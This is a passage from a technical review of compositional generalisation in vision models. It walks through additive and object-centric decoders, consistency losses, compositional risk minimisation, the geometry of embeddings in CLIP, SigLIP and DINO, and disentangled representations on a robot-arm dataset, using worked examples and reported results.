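Feature learning doesn't keep the factors apart by itself either. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks to compute a separate function of each of four independent inputs. Ordinary training produced networks that mixed the inputs and then unmixed them. Adding noise of constant size to the units didn't change this, because such noise is equivalent to an L2 penalty, which doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Noise that grew with a unit's activity did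 produce four separate pathways, but the number of training examples this required grew exponentially with the number of factors. Networks that started with separate pathways generalised well beyond their training data.

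## Generative models with guarantees for new combinations

The decoders in the spot-drawing task had exact inputs and enough capacity, but they failed because many functions fit the training images and only some of them draw the missing images correctly. Several theorems guarantee success on new combinations if we restrict the decoder to the same form as the process that generated the images.

### Three images that determine a fourth

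The simplest such form is a sum. Suppose a scene contains two objects with factors z₁ and z₂, and each adds its own contribution to the image:

x = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂).

Let each object have two possible states, and let the image have three pixels:

φ₁(a) = (2, 0, 1), φ₁(a′) = (0, 3, 1)
φ₂(b) = (0, 1, 4), φ₂(b′) = (1, 0, 2)

The training data contain three of the four combinations:

x(a, b) = (2, 1, 5)
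x(a′, b) = (0, 4, 5)
x(a, b′) = (3, 0, 3)

Moving the first object from a to a′ changes the image by (−2, 3, 0). Because the image is a sum of the objects' contributions, this change doesn't depend on the second object, so adding it to x(a, b′) gives (1, 3, 3), the correct image for (a′, b′).

This works even though the images don't determine φ₁ and φ₂. If we add (1, 1, 1) to both values of φ₁ and subtract it from both values of φ₂, every image stays the same.

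Unlike Lippl and Stachenfeld's kernel models, this sum has no extra term for each training pair, so it can't store corrections that disappear on new pairs.

### Finding the parts without labels

In the example, we knew the state of each object. In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) proved that an autoencoder can recover the factors from images alone. They group the factors into blocks. For two moving balls, for example, each ball's horizontal and vertical positions form one block. The decoder draws one image per block and adds these images together.

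The generator must be smooth, invertible and additive over the blocks, and each block's contribution must be invertible on its own. The learned decoder must have the same form, and the autoencoder must reconstruct the training images perfectly. The training support can have almost any shape if it is connected and made up of solid regions, without stray points or lines. The factors can depend on one another.

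The last requirement is that the generator be "sufficiently nonlinear", and the proof shows why. Take two blocks with one factor each, and let v be the map from the learned code c to the true factors. Perfect reconstruction means that

φ̂₁(c₁) + φ̂₂(c₂) = φ₁(v₁(c)) + φ₂(v₂(c)),

where the hats mark the learned parts. Now differentiate both sides once with respect to c₁ and once with respect to c₂. The left side becomes zero, because neither term depends on both coordinates. The right side gives

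φ₁″·∂₁v₁·∂₂v₁ + φ₁′·∂₁∂₂v₁ + φ₂″·∂₁v₂·∂₂v₂ + φ₂′·∂₁∂₂v₂ = 0.

The derivatives φ₁′, φ₁″, φ₂′ and φ₂″ are vectors with one entry per pixel. Sufficient nonlinearity means that these four vectors are linearly independent, so the sum can be zero only if every coefficient is zero. In particular, ∂₁v₁·∂₂v₁ = 0, so z₁ depends on only one coordinate of the code near any given point. The same holds for z₂, and because v is invertible, the two factors can't depend on the same coordinate. Because the support is connected, the coordinate that each factor depends on is the same everywhere.

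Each learned part therefore matches a true part for every value seen in training, up to a constant that cancels in the sum. Adding the parts gives the right image for every combination of those values, including combinations that never occurred in training.

The proof fails if the generator is linear, because the second derivatives are then zero. No proof could work in this case, since any invertible mixing of the code fits the images equally well. The images also need at least four pixels for four vectors to be independent, and at least ten for two balls that each move in two dimensions, but any real image has that many.

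To test the theorem, Lachapelle and colleagues trained autoencoders on 64 × 64 images of two balls that moved up and down, leaving out every image in which both balls were in the upper half. The additive decoder could draw the missing images, but an ordinary decoder could not. The additive model's code scored 91.5 out of 100 for matching the true factors on familiar combinations and 89.5 on new ones, while the ordinary model's code scored 70.6 and 73.7. Because the gap is at least as large on familiar combinations, these scores mainly show that additivity improved disentanglement. The additive model's lower reconstruction error on the missing images is better evidence of extrapolation.

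According to the paper, disentanglement alone does not ensure generalisation to new combinations, because two decoders can agree on every training combination and disagree on others. In 2021, Montero and colleagues trained a decoder on the true factors without restricting its form, and its failure on new combinations is consistent with this explanation.

An additive decoder would not have solved that task either. A single object's shape and position don't contribute separate images that can be added together, so they have to share a block. "A square on the right" is then a new value of that block, and the theorem covers only new combinations of values that each appeared in training. The same applies to the x and y coordinates of Liang and colleagues' spot.

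*Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (Montero, Bowers and Malhotra, 2024) nevertheless reports some success with new combinations of properties within an object. The models were object-centric, meaning each object has its own part of the code. The additive theorem doesn't explain this result.

### One object in front of another

The additive rule also fails when objects overlap. Suppose a pixel's value is 0 when it is empty, 0.8 when it shows only the front object, and 0.5 when it shows only the back object. The rule then predicts 0.8 + 0.5 − 0 = 1.3 when both objects cover the pixel, but the correct value is 0.8 because the front object hides the back one. For this reason, Lachapelle and colleagues removed images with overlapping balls from their two-dimensional dataset.

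One solution is to give the decoder the rule for combining objects. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, studied generators of the form

x = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φₖ(zₖ)),

where C is known and could, for example, lay one object's image over another's. The decoder receives the true factors and has to learn only the parts φ₁ to φₖ.

Their theorem places two main conditions on the training data. Every value of each object's factors must occur, and each part must be visible often enough for us to reconstruct it. When objects overlap, this second condition means that for every state of the object behind, each of its pixels must be uncovered in at least one training image. The functions must also be smooth enough, and the learned and true parts must agree at one starting point.

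The proof uses the chain rule:

∂x/∂zⱼ = (∂C/∂φⱼ) · (∂φⱼ/∂zⱼ).

The training images determine the left side, and the form of C is known, so we can try to solve for the last factor, which describes how object j's image changes. A hidden pixel blocks this step, because changes to it leave x unchanged. The proof therefore adds up the equations from several training images in which object j is in the same state while the others move. Once every pixel has been visible in at least one of these images, the combined equation has a unique solution. Integrating from the starting point gives φⱼ, and applying C gives the image for any combination.

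The experiments used two shapes, or sprites, that varied in position, shape, size and colour. The table compares a single network to a decoder that draws each sprite separately and then applies C. R² measures fit and is negative when a model does worse than predicting the average image.

| Training combinations | Decoder | R², familiar | R², all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of everything | single network | 0.931 | 0.931 |
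| One sprite varies at a time | single network | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| One sprite varies at a time | separate parts | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Only pairs of similar sprites | separate parts | 0.954 | 0.945 |
| One at a time, some values missing | separate parts | 0.954 | 0.895 |

The single network had about as many parameters as the decoder with separate parts and could fit all combinations when trained on a sample of them, so its failure came from the choice of training data. However, the comparison favours the decoder with separate parts, because it didn't have to learn how sprites cover each other.

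When training left out some positions, the errors appeared exactly there. R² over all combinations dropped to 0.589 when the two sprites were always so similar that one kept hiding parts of the other. But the conditions are stricter than necessary. Wiedemer and colleagues got an R² of 0.979 with a version of C that includes transparency, even though no training set can meet the visibility condition for that version.

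### Allowing limited interactions

In many cases we don't know C. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, instead limit how complex the interactions between blocks can be. At order 0, different blocks never affect the same pixel at the same time. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, had already proved that a model can identify objects in this case, even if the objects depend on one another. At order 1, blocks can affect the same pixel but their effects add up, so ∂²x/∂z₁∂z₂ = 0. This is the additive decoder. At order 2, the second mixed derivative can be nonzero but has to be constant, which for two single-number factors gives

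x = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂) + w·z₁·z₂.

Here w is a vector with one entry per pixel. For a general order n, the interaction is a polynomial of degree at most n in the factors.

Three combinations no longer determine the fourth, because w is unknown. A full square of four does determine it. Consider a single pixel with these values:

x(0, 0) = 0, x(1, 0) = 1, x(0, 1) = 5, x(1, 1) = 9.

The additive rule would predict 6 at (1, 1), so the interaction contributes w = 3. If training also includes x(2, 0) = 4 and x(0, 2) = 10, we can predict x(2, 2) = 4 + 10 + 3·2·2 = 26, whereas the additive rule would give 14. The general proof uses the same idea. When only z₂ varies, the effect of a small change in z₁ is a polynomial in z₂, so its values on a short interval determine it everywhere on that line.

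To identify the blocks as well, the theory assumes that factors interact in a more complex way within a block than across blocks, which is the asymmetry in the paper's title. If a learned code split one object across two blocks, the decoder couldn't reproduce the more complex interaction between the object's halves, because it allows only simpler interactions between blocks. Under further technical conditions, Brady and colleagues proved identifiability and generalisation for orders 0, 1 and 2, and conjectured that the results extend to higher orders.

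These polynomials can still at best approximate an opaque object moving in front of another. While the front object is far from a given pixel, small movements don't change whether it covers that pixel. A polynomial that is constant over such a range of positions is constant everywhere, so it can't also describe the change when the object covers the pixel.

The paper's experiments tested whether models separate objects, not whether they handle new combinations. The researchers trained a Transformer autoencoder with the VAE's KL penalty and an interaction penalty, which penalises pixels that draw on several blocks at once. On images of sprites, the two penalties together raised a score for separating objects from 80.5 to 93.6. The KL penalty alone raised it to 92.6, so the interaction penalty, the part specific to this theory, added only one point.

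### Decoders that generalise and encoders that don't

A decoder's guarantee for new combinations doesn't extend to the encoder. Suppose an encoder has to infer the first object's state from the three-pixel images at the start of this section. The rules "a′ if the first pixel is 0, otherwise a" and "a′ if the second pixel is above 2, otherwise a" are both right for all three training images, so training on those images can't distinguish between them. On the new image, (1, 3, 3), the first rule wrongly gives a and the second correctly gives a′. The additive form of the decoder doesn't constrain the encoder on images it has never received. The 2022 encoders that assigned squares on the right to familiar codes were unconstrained in the same way.

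Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, use the decoder to supply the missing images. Their method encodes two training images and builds a new code c′ by taking some objects from one and some from the other. It then decodes c′ into an image and asks the encoder to recover c′ from it. Writing f for the encoder and D for the decoder, the consistency loss is

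E ‖ f(D(c′)) − c′ ‖².

In the small example, the decoder can combine a′ from the second training image with b′ from the third to produce (1, 3, 3). The rule based on the first pixel then makes an error during training, which the loss penalises.

The paper proves that an autoencoder with an additive decoder generalises to all combinations if its reconstruction and consistency losses are both zero. The proof assumes that each pixel depends on at most one object at a time and that the parts of an object can't be described independently. Every state of each object must occur in training, and the training support must be convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

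The consistency loss relies on the decoder being accurate. If the decoder draws an ellipse when the code specifies a square, the encoder learns to encode ellipses as squares. The decoder therefore needs a guarantee first.

Wiedemer and colleagues tested the method on images of two sprites that never overlapped, training only on a diagonal strip of combinations. They also modified Slot Attention, a widely used object-centric model in which parts of the code compete to represent parts of the image. Its usual decoder is not additive, because each object's mask depends on the others. The table shows R² on new combinations after each successive change. On familiar combinations, every version scored 0.99 on both measures.

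| Version | Recovery of factors | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| with an additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| and the consistency loss | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| and a fixed starting point for the encoder | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The additive decoder alone barely changed these scores, as we would expect if the encoder was still failing. Maps of the decoder's error showed that it generalised once it was additive. The last change removed the random starting values that Slot Attention normally uses, which make it hard for the encoder to return the same code twice. Because the researchers added the changes in sequence, the table doesn't show how well the consistency loss would work with the usual decoder.

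The method also needs the recombined codes to make sense. In more complex scenes, choosing objects at random could produce an image with two backgrounds, so the paper suggests that a more careful selection method will be necessary.

### Whether perception needs a decoder

Many of the most successful vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2, map images directly to codes and have no decoder to invert. In *Generation Is Required for Data-Efficient Perception*, Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue that such models can't be constrained in the ways that guarantee compositional generalisation. They assume the true generator has the form described in *Interaction Asymmetry*.

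For a decoder, the restriction is on derivatives with respect to the factors, such as ∂²x/∂z₁∂z₂ = 0. We can impose it on unseen combinations because we can construct their codes from factor values seen in training. The corresponding restriction on an encoder applies only along the data manifold, so to impose it on new combinations we would need to know where the manifold lies among images that nobody has observed.

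The main theorem shows that, without that knowledge, the permitted form of generator puts almost no constraint on the encoder's derivatives at any given image. It applies when K factors produce images with at least K³ pixels, so 1,000 pixels are enough for ten factors. For any image, any second derivatives of the encoder at that image and almost any first derivatives, some generator of the permitted form has an inverse with exactly those derivatives. A penalty on the encoder's derivatives over all pixel directions therefore has no general pattern to enforce.

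This rules out one natural kind of restriction, but extending the conclusion to all architectures and penalties is an inference. The paper discusses an exception in which objects never affect the same pixels, so the inverse has a simpler structure that an encoder could exploit. Camposampiero and colleagues also tested networks with separate subnetworks, which improved considerably on new combinations without a decoder, though they come with no guarantee.

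Brady and colleagues trained encoders on photorealistic computer-generated images of animals against various backgrounds. All the encoders were nearly perfect on familiar combinations, but on new pairings of animal and background, accuracy was close to zero for those trained with labels and 7.9% for a VAE's encoder. Accuracy was between 53% and 65% on new pairings of animal and texture. On new pairs of animals that never overlapped, it was at least 95.9%, in line with the exception in the theory.

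They then improved the VAEs in two ways. One was replay, which trains the encoder with the consistency loss. The other was search, which starts from the encoder's guess and adjusts the code by gradient descent until the decoder's image matches the input:

minimise ‖ x − D(c) ‖² over c.

Replay clearly raised accuracy on new pairings of animal and background, and search raised it further. The VAEs were the same and had no additional training images, so this is good evidence that inverting the decoder helps. Search also helped with textures, but replay was not possible there because the blocks held whole animals and backgrounds, and the researchers couldn't exchange a texture by itself.

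The results don't show that the decoder needs the exact form assumed in the theory. The main experiments only encouraged that form through a penalty on attention, and the paper reports that less constrained Transformer decoders could also generalise. The decoder isn't always necessary at test time, because an encoder trained with replay can work alone.

A later version of the paper, retitled *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, acknowledges that simpler restrictions don't necessarily lead to better generalisation in practice. In the same experiments, encoders without a decoder also did well on new combinations if they were pretrained at large scale, as DINOv2 and SigLIP2 were. The remaining argument for generation is that it can generalise to new combinations with less data.

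## The geometry of image embeddings that generalise to new combinations

DINOv2 and SigLIP2 recognised many new combinations in those experiments without a decoder, and the theorems about generators don't explain how. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) assumed that linear classifiers trained on an encoder's codes, also called embeddings, generalise to every combination. They concluded that each code must then be a sum of one vector per factor, and that changes in different factors must move the code in perpendicular directions.

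### Three requirements

The framework keeps the encoder fixed and trains one linear classifier per factor on the embeddings of some combinations of factor values. A rule defines which sets of combinations are acceptable for training.

The first requirement, divisibility, is that the classifiers can give every combination of answers, so one region of the code space corresponds to "blue circle", another to "red circle", and so on. Transferability requires the classifiers to be right about all combinations after training on any acceptable set. Stability requires classifiers trained on different acceptable sets to assign the same probabilities to every image. Transferability implies divisibility, but divisibility is useful on its own because it limits how small the code can be.

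Take two factors, colour and shape, with these codes:

red square (0, 0), blue square (4, 0), red circle (0, 4), blue circle (4, 4).

Suppose we can train on any three of the four combinations. The classifiers learn by gradient descent on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. With enough training, each classifier approaches the boundary with the largest margin, which lies halfway between the two classes at their closest points. Whichever three combinations we use, the boundary between red and blue is x = 2 and the boundary between square and circle is y = 2, so all three requirements hold.

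Now move the blue circle to (5, 5). Training on any three combinations still gives the right colour and shape for all four, but the colour boundary depends on which one we leave out:

| Left out of training | Boundary between red and blue |
|---|---|
| blue circle | x = 2 |
| red circle | x = 2 |
| blue square | 5x + y = 17 |
| red square | 5x − y = 8 |

The first boundary classifies an image with the code (3, 1) as blue, but the third classifies it as red. This example satisfies transferability but not stability.

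### Why the codes form right angles

The main proposition covers K factors with two values each, linear classifiers, and gradient descent on cross-entropy. The training sets can follow either of two rules. The first allows any set of 2^(K−1) + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. The second requires an anchor combination and the K combinations that differ from it in one factor. For ten factors, the training set therefore contains 513 or 11 of the 1,024 combinations. For two factors, both rules allow any three of the four.

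If the three requirements hold, then the code of every combination z is

c(z) = u₁(z₁) + … + u_K(z_K),

and for any two different factors i and j,

(uᵢ(1) − uᵢ(0)) · (uⱼ(1) − uⱼ(0)) = 0.

In the first version of the example, changing red to blue always adds (4, 0), and changing a square to a circle always adds (0, 4). In the second version, changing red to blue adds (4, 0) to a square but (5, 1) to a circle, so the codes can't be the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector.

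The published proof uses the smaller training sets. Suppose the anchor is a red square. The blue square is then the only blue training example, so it must lie exactly on the margin. Training settles the direction of the weights but keeps increasing their length, so the proof fixes the scale by giving points on the margin a score of 1 or −1. By choosing other anchors, we can make any code the only example of its colour. Stability means the classifier is the same for every anchor, so every code has a colour score of exactly 1 or −1, and changing the shape doesn't affect the score.

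The weights of a largest-margin classifier point along the shortest line between the two classes. Here that line runs from the blue square to some mixture of the red training codes. If the mixture includes a red circle, moving along the line makes the code more circular. When the blue square is the anchor instead, the red square is the only red example, and the shortest line runs from it to a mixture of blue codes. Moving along this line either makes the code more circular or leaves its shape score unchanged. Stability makes the two moves exact opposites, so neither can change the shape score. The first mixture therefore contains no circles, and the shortest line runs directly from the blue square to the red square.

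The same argument applies to every other factor and every anchor. Changing the colour therefore always adds the same vector, in the direction of the colour classifier's weights, so the code is a sum of one vector per factor. Changing the shape doesn't affect the colour score, so the vector it adds must be perpendicular to those weights, and therefore to the colour change.

Uselis and colleagues also proved the converse for two-valued factors. For each factor, every acceptable training set contains two combinations that differ only in that factor. If the changes for different factors are perpendicular, no two points from opposite classes can be closer together than this pair. The pair therefore determines the boundary, which is the same for every acceptable training set.

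### How much depends on stability

The example with the blue circle at (5, 5) shows that answers can be correct on every new combination without this geometry, even when we retrain on every acceptable set. The claim in the paper's title that generalisation "requires" the geometry therefore depends on stability, which is a stronger demand than compositional generalisation as researchers usually measure it. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation and suggest studying approximate versions. They argue that without it, boundaries could pass arbitrarily close to the codes, so that small changes would alter the answers. But moving one corner of a square from (4, 4) to (5, 5) doesn't bring the boundaries that close.

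The need for right angles also depends on the training procedure. Take a slanted version of the example:

red square (0, 0), blue square (4, 0), red circle (3, 2), blue circle (7, 2).

These codes are sums, because changing red to blue always adds (4, 0) and changing a square to a circle always adds (3, 2). But if we leave the red circle out of training, gradient descent approaches the shape boundary 3x + 2y = 18.5 and classifies the red circle as a square. A learner designed for sums can calculate the missing code as (7, 2) − (4, 0) + (0, 0) = (3, 2) and then choose the boundary y = 1, which classifies all four correctly. The paper describes a general version of this method, which recovers the vectors by solving linear equations. So codes that are sums can be enough for generalisation if the classes are linearly separable and the learner is suitable. If the colour and shape changes are also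 at right angles, an ordinary learner generalises too.

Another limitation is that only the classifiers are retrained, while the encoder already has a code for every combination. The encoders that Montero and colleagues studied in 2022 failed at the encoding stage, giving squares on the right the codes of other shapes. The proposition describes where the codes of unseen combinations must be, but not how to train an encoder to put them there.

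### Right angles without separate coordinates

If we rotate the square example by 45 degrees, each code is still the sum of a colour part and a shape part, and changes in colour are still perpendicular to changes in shape, but both coordinates now depend on both colour and shape. Largest-margin training is rotationally invariant in Ng's sense, so no condition derived from it could single out particular axes.

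A code with a separate coordinate for each factor has the required geometry if the separation holds for all combinations, but a code can have that geometry without giving each factor its own coordinate. The geometry is closer to the block-based definition of Higgins and colleagues, and to the separate subspaces that Lepori and colleagues found in vision transformers.

Linear classifiers can recognise every combination of K factors only if the embedding has at least K dimensions. When each factor has two values, its classifier divides the space with one flat boundary, and the K boundaries together must create 2ᴷ regions, one for each combination. Two dimensions are too few for three factors, for example, because three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions and three factors need eight. The minimum doesn't depend on the number of values per factor, because a factor's values can lie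 in order along a single line.

A stricter classifier, which gives one fixed score to the right value and another to all wrong values, needs at least 1 + K(n − 1) dimensions for K factors with n values each. For ten factors with 100 values each, that is 991 dimensions instead of 10. When Uselis and colleagues optimised codes directly, without images, cross-entropy came close to the lower minimum of K dimensions. A loss that treats each value as a separate yes-or-no question, as SigLIP's does, needed about 2K. A model that stores more features than it has dimensions can't keep them all perpendicular, and some researchers connect this overlap with adversarial examples.

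### Measurements on CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

Uselis and colleagues tested how closely existing encoders from three families match this geometry. CLIP and SigLIP learn by matching images with captions, and DINO learns from images alone. The test images came from MPI3D, a version of dSprites with added colours, and PUG-Animal, a set of computer-generated animals with varying backgrounds, sizes and textures.

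They estimated the vector for each factor value by averaging the centred codes of all images with that value. They then calculated how much of the variation in the codes the sums of these vectors explain:

R² = 1 − Σ ‖c − Σᵢ uᵢ(zᵢ)‖² / Σ ‖c − c̄‖²,

where c̄ is the average code and the outer sums run over all images. For dSprites, 49 vectors have to account for 180,000 codes. The researchers kept only the directions that linear probes use and rescaled them to equal variance, because otherwise one strong factor can hide the failure of another. In an artificial example, a code with no information about the second factor had an R² of 0.99 before rescaling and 0.56 after it.

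For the pretrained encoders, the sums explained roughly half of the variation (R² between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline). Each combination in these datasets corresponds to one image, so most of the remaining variation must come from interactions between factors. This remainder was spread over many directions, and no small set of interactions dominated.

The absolute cosine between two directions measures how close they are to orthogonal, from 0 for perpendicular directions to 1 for parallel ones. It averaged 0.09 to 0.12 between values of different factors and 0.53 to 0.55 between values of the same factor. In an untrained network, the average between different factors was 0.32, so training seems to bring these directions closer to right angles. But low cosines are common in high-dimensional embeddings. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have an average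 absolute cosine of about 0.03, so the measured directions overlap more than independent random ones would.

To study the link with generalisation, the researchers trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on unseen ones. On all three datasets, encoders with a higher R² were generally more accurate. This relation persisted when they trained on between 0.1% and 99.9% of the combinations, and when they replaced the trained probes with captions such as "A picture of a small object". The paper shows the relation in scatter plots but doesn't report a correlation coefficient. A higher R² made less difference once accuracy was close to its ceiling, mainly on dSprites and MPI3D.

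This correlation doesn't show that the geometry causes the generalisation. An encoder that represents the factors poorly tends to have both a low R² and inaccurate probes, even on familiar combinations. Matching these encoders on their accuracy for familiar combinations would help control for this, much as Nai and colleagues matched theirs on probe accuracy.

### Calculating the probability of a missing group

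Another way to guarantee generalisation is to make assumptions about the images instead of the code. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, assume that the probability of an image x given its factors has the form

p(x | z) = exp(−E₁(x, z₁) − … − E_K(x, z_K)) / N(z),

where N(z) makes the probabilities add up to one. Each energy Eᵢ is low when the image fits the value of factor i, so a likely image has to fit all the values reasonably well. The energies can be almost any functions, and the same factors can produce many different images. This makes the assumption more flexible than the additive decoders of the previous section, where the pixels themselves are sums.

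Their main example is Waterbirds, a set of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land. Suppose waterbirds on land are missing from training. For any image, the total energy of the missing group is

E(waterbird, land) = E(waterbird, water) − E(landbird, water) + E(landbird, land).

Each combination can be written as a list of 0s and 1s that marks its factor values. More generally, the guarantee covers every combination whose list is a weighted sum of the training lists, with weights that add up to 1 and may be negative. Mahajan and colleagues call this set the discrete affine hull and prove that the assumption doesn't guarantee generalisation beyond it.

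Three factors with 100 values each have a million combinations, but the hull of 298 well-chosen ones covers them all. If we draw combinations at random, the paper's bound gives about 15,200 draws for a more than 90% chance of covering them all, provided that the number of values is large enough for the theorem to apply.

An ordinary classifier that predicts the group assigns zero probability to any group absent from training. Compositional risk minimisation (CRM) instead trains a classifier whose score for each group is the sum of one term per factor and a bias for that group. It then uses the training images to calculate biases for the test groups, including the missing one, assuming all groups are equally common. If the energy assumption holds and the trained classifier matches the training probabilities exactly, the classifier with the new biases is the best possible one for the test data.

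The researchers removed one group at a time and fine-tuned pretrained networks on the rest. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, averaged over the removed groups. The rivals are three other methods that use group labels, and "old biases" means CRM without the recalculation.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best rival | CRM, old biases | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0% | 75.5% | 55.7% | 78.7% |
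| CelebA (faces) | 39.0% | 67.8% | 58.9% | 81.8% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 7.5% | 55.0% | 30.4% | 58.7% |
| NICO++ (objects in varied settings) | 35.3% | 36.7% | 31.0% | 40.3% |

CRM also led on the two remaining datasets, by about 2 and 5 points. Its lead on NICO++ is uncertain because the standard error was 4.3 points. The drop without recalculated biases is good evidence that recalculating them matters, since the rest of the method stays the same. Nobody knows whether the photographs satisfy the energy assumption, so the results support the method more directly than they support the theorem.

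### More images or more combinations

An encoder trained from scratch has to learn a suitable geometry from the combinations in its training data. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained ResNet-50 networks to predict two factors. They varied how many values each factor had and how many values of the other factor each value was paired with in training. They chose the training checkpoint with the best test accuracy, which makes the results somewhat optimistic.

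When each factor had three values, and each value was paired in training with two values of the other factor, the networks were almost perfectly accurate on familiar combinations. On new combinations, accuracy fell by about 78 percentage points for coloured handwritten digits, but by 3 for the orientation of some artificial shapes. Training on more values and more pairings improved generalisation.

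Using up to four times as many images of the same combinations still left a gap of 60 to 80 points. However, each value had only one partner in this test. If every 1 is red and every 2 is blue, a network can use colour to predict both colour and digit without making any training errors, however many such images it sees. The experiment therefore shows that more images can't separate perfectly correlated factors, but it is weak evidence about whether more data helps when the correlation is imperfect.

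The geometry changed as training covered more of the possible combinations. When training covered less than about 10% of them, the networks' embeddings didn't represent the factors reliably, and accuracy on new combinations was close to chance. Between 25% and 75%, a linear probe trained on all combinations could read the factors, and the networks' own accuracy on new combinations reached 60% to 80%. Above 75%, R² exceeded 0.8, the average cosine between factors fell below 0.2, and accuracy on new combinations passed 90% on most datasets. These R² values don't include the rescaling used in 2026, so they aren't directly comparable with those for CLIP and DINO.

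In the same paper, Uselis and colleagues proved that two partners per value can be enough if the codes are already exact sums. For two factors with 100 values each, that is 200 combinations out of 10,000. But the networks trained from scratch developed codes close to such sums only when training covered most of the combinations.

The proof also assumes that the vectors for the two factors, with n values each, span 2n − 1 dimensions. This is doubtful for ordered factors such as size. In the 2026 measurements on one CLIP-type model, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among the vectors for the six dSprites sizes.

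Pretrained encoders offer a way to use the result without first training on most combinations. When the vectors were estimated from two partners per value, the best encoder on each dataset identified at least one factor with more than 90% accuracy on new combinations. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 on shape, size and orientation, but no encoder was perfect. Ordinary probes trained on the same encoders kept improving in accuracy as the researchers added combinations.

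## Transfer to new domains: a robot arm and cell microscopy

When researchers train a predictor on a frozen encoder, data from a new domain may fall outside the training data of the predictor alone or of the encoder as well. *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) compared these two cases using images of a robot arm. More disentangled representations transferred better when the encoder's training data had covered the test images, but hardly better when it had not.

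### A robot arm in simulation and in reality

The images show a robot finger with three joints and a cube in a bowl-shaped stage. Seven factors vary: the three joint angles, the cube's two position coordinates, its rotation and its colour. The finger can't pass through the cube or the floor, so some combinations never occur and the factors are correlated, unlike those of dSprites or Shapes3D. The dataset has a million simulated images, which cover about 0.065% of the possible combinations, and 1,809 labelled photographs of the real robot.

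Dittadi and colleagues trained 1,080 β-VAEs, half on single images and half on pairs that differed in one factor. Only the models trained on pairs became highly disentangled, and 29% of those had a DCI disentanglement score above 0.99. The researchers then trained gradient-boosted trees and small neural networks to recover every factor except colour from the frozen codes.

The encoders were trained on cubes in eight colours. To test a shift that was new only to the predictor, the researchers trained the predictor on some of these colours, such as red, and tested it on the rest. To test a shift that was also new to the encoder, they trained the predictor on all eight colours and tested it on four colours that the encoder had not been trained on, or on the photographs.

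When the colours were new only to the predictor, more disentangled codes gave lower errors. The relation was strong for trees and mild for neural networks, which improved only at very high disentanglement. When the colours were also new to the encoder, the relation was weaker but still noticeable for trees. On the photographs, the relation was minor at best.

A small example shows why trees benefit more. Let p be the cube's position and h its hue, with h = 0 for red. In a disentangled code, the hue coordinate is constant across the red training cubes, so a tree can't split on it, and a new colour can't affect the prediction. Now rotate the code by 45 degrees:

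c₁′ = (p + h)/√2, c₂′ = (p − h)/√2.

Among red cubes, c₁′ alone determines the position, so a tree may use only that coordinate. For a cube with h = 0.4, the tree will then predict roughly p + 0.4. A linear predictor with an L2 penalty gives both coordinates equal weight, so the hue cancels out. Going by Ng's argument, neural networks are probably closer to the linear predictor.

None of this helps if the encoder gives a new colour the wrong code, much as encoders did with held-out factor combinations. Adding noise to the encoder's training images clearly improved transfer when the shift was new to the encoder, and had no effect otherwise. When the encoder was trained with noise, the predictors located the cube in real photographs with an average error below 5% of the range along each axis.

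However, the benefit for predictors might not come from the axes. More disentangled codes also gave more accurate predictions on familiar images, and the most disentangled models all had the advantage of training on pairs.

*Transferring disentangled representations* (2024) found that disentanglement can transfer between synthetic datasets, especially if they share factors. For example, a single coordinate from an encoder trained on coloured dSprites was enough to classify the floor hue or wall hue in Shapes3D, without further training the encoder. Orientation was harder to recover, even when it varied in both datasets.

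### Reaching for the cube

In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) tested whether disentanglement also helps a robot to act. They trained 240 encoders with ten-coordinate codes, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task, to train 11,520 control policies on the frozen codes. Each policy received the code for a camera image and the joint angles and velocities of the robot's finger, and had to move the finger to a cube or push the cube to a target. The cube had one of four colours during this training.

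When the policies had to reach for cubes in colours that appeared in the encoder's training data but not in their own, their rewards correlated weakly with some disentanglement scores. The correlation disappeared when Träuble and colleagues compared encoders from which a small neural network could recover the factors equally well, much as Nai and colleagues had done for visual puzzles. For colours that were also new to the encoder, disentanglement didn't correlate with reward even without this control.

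The researchers repeated every experiment with an L1 penalty on the policy's first layer, to bias the policies towards using separate axes. The penalty generally improved transfer, but they found no clear link between the improvement and disentanglement. Lachapelle and colleagues' argument for sparse predictors may apply only weakly here, because the code had only ten coordinates and the policies trained for at least 400,000 steps. Still, the result is evidence against the claim in *DARLA* that disentanglement makes such agents more robust.

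Many policies transferred well anyway. When the researchers replaced the cube with a sphere of a familiar colour, every reaching policy brought the finger within 5 cm of it on average, although the encoders had trained only on cubes. The best predictor of a policy's success under a given shift was a quick test of how accurately a small network could still recover the factors under the same kind of shift. Träuble and colleagues used this test, with labelled photographs, to select 50 reaching policies for the real robot. About 80% of them brought the finger within 5 cm of a green or blue cube without further training. Because the policies were selected this way, this figure is higher than we should expect for typical policies.

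### A stable block and a changing block

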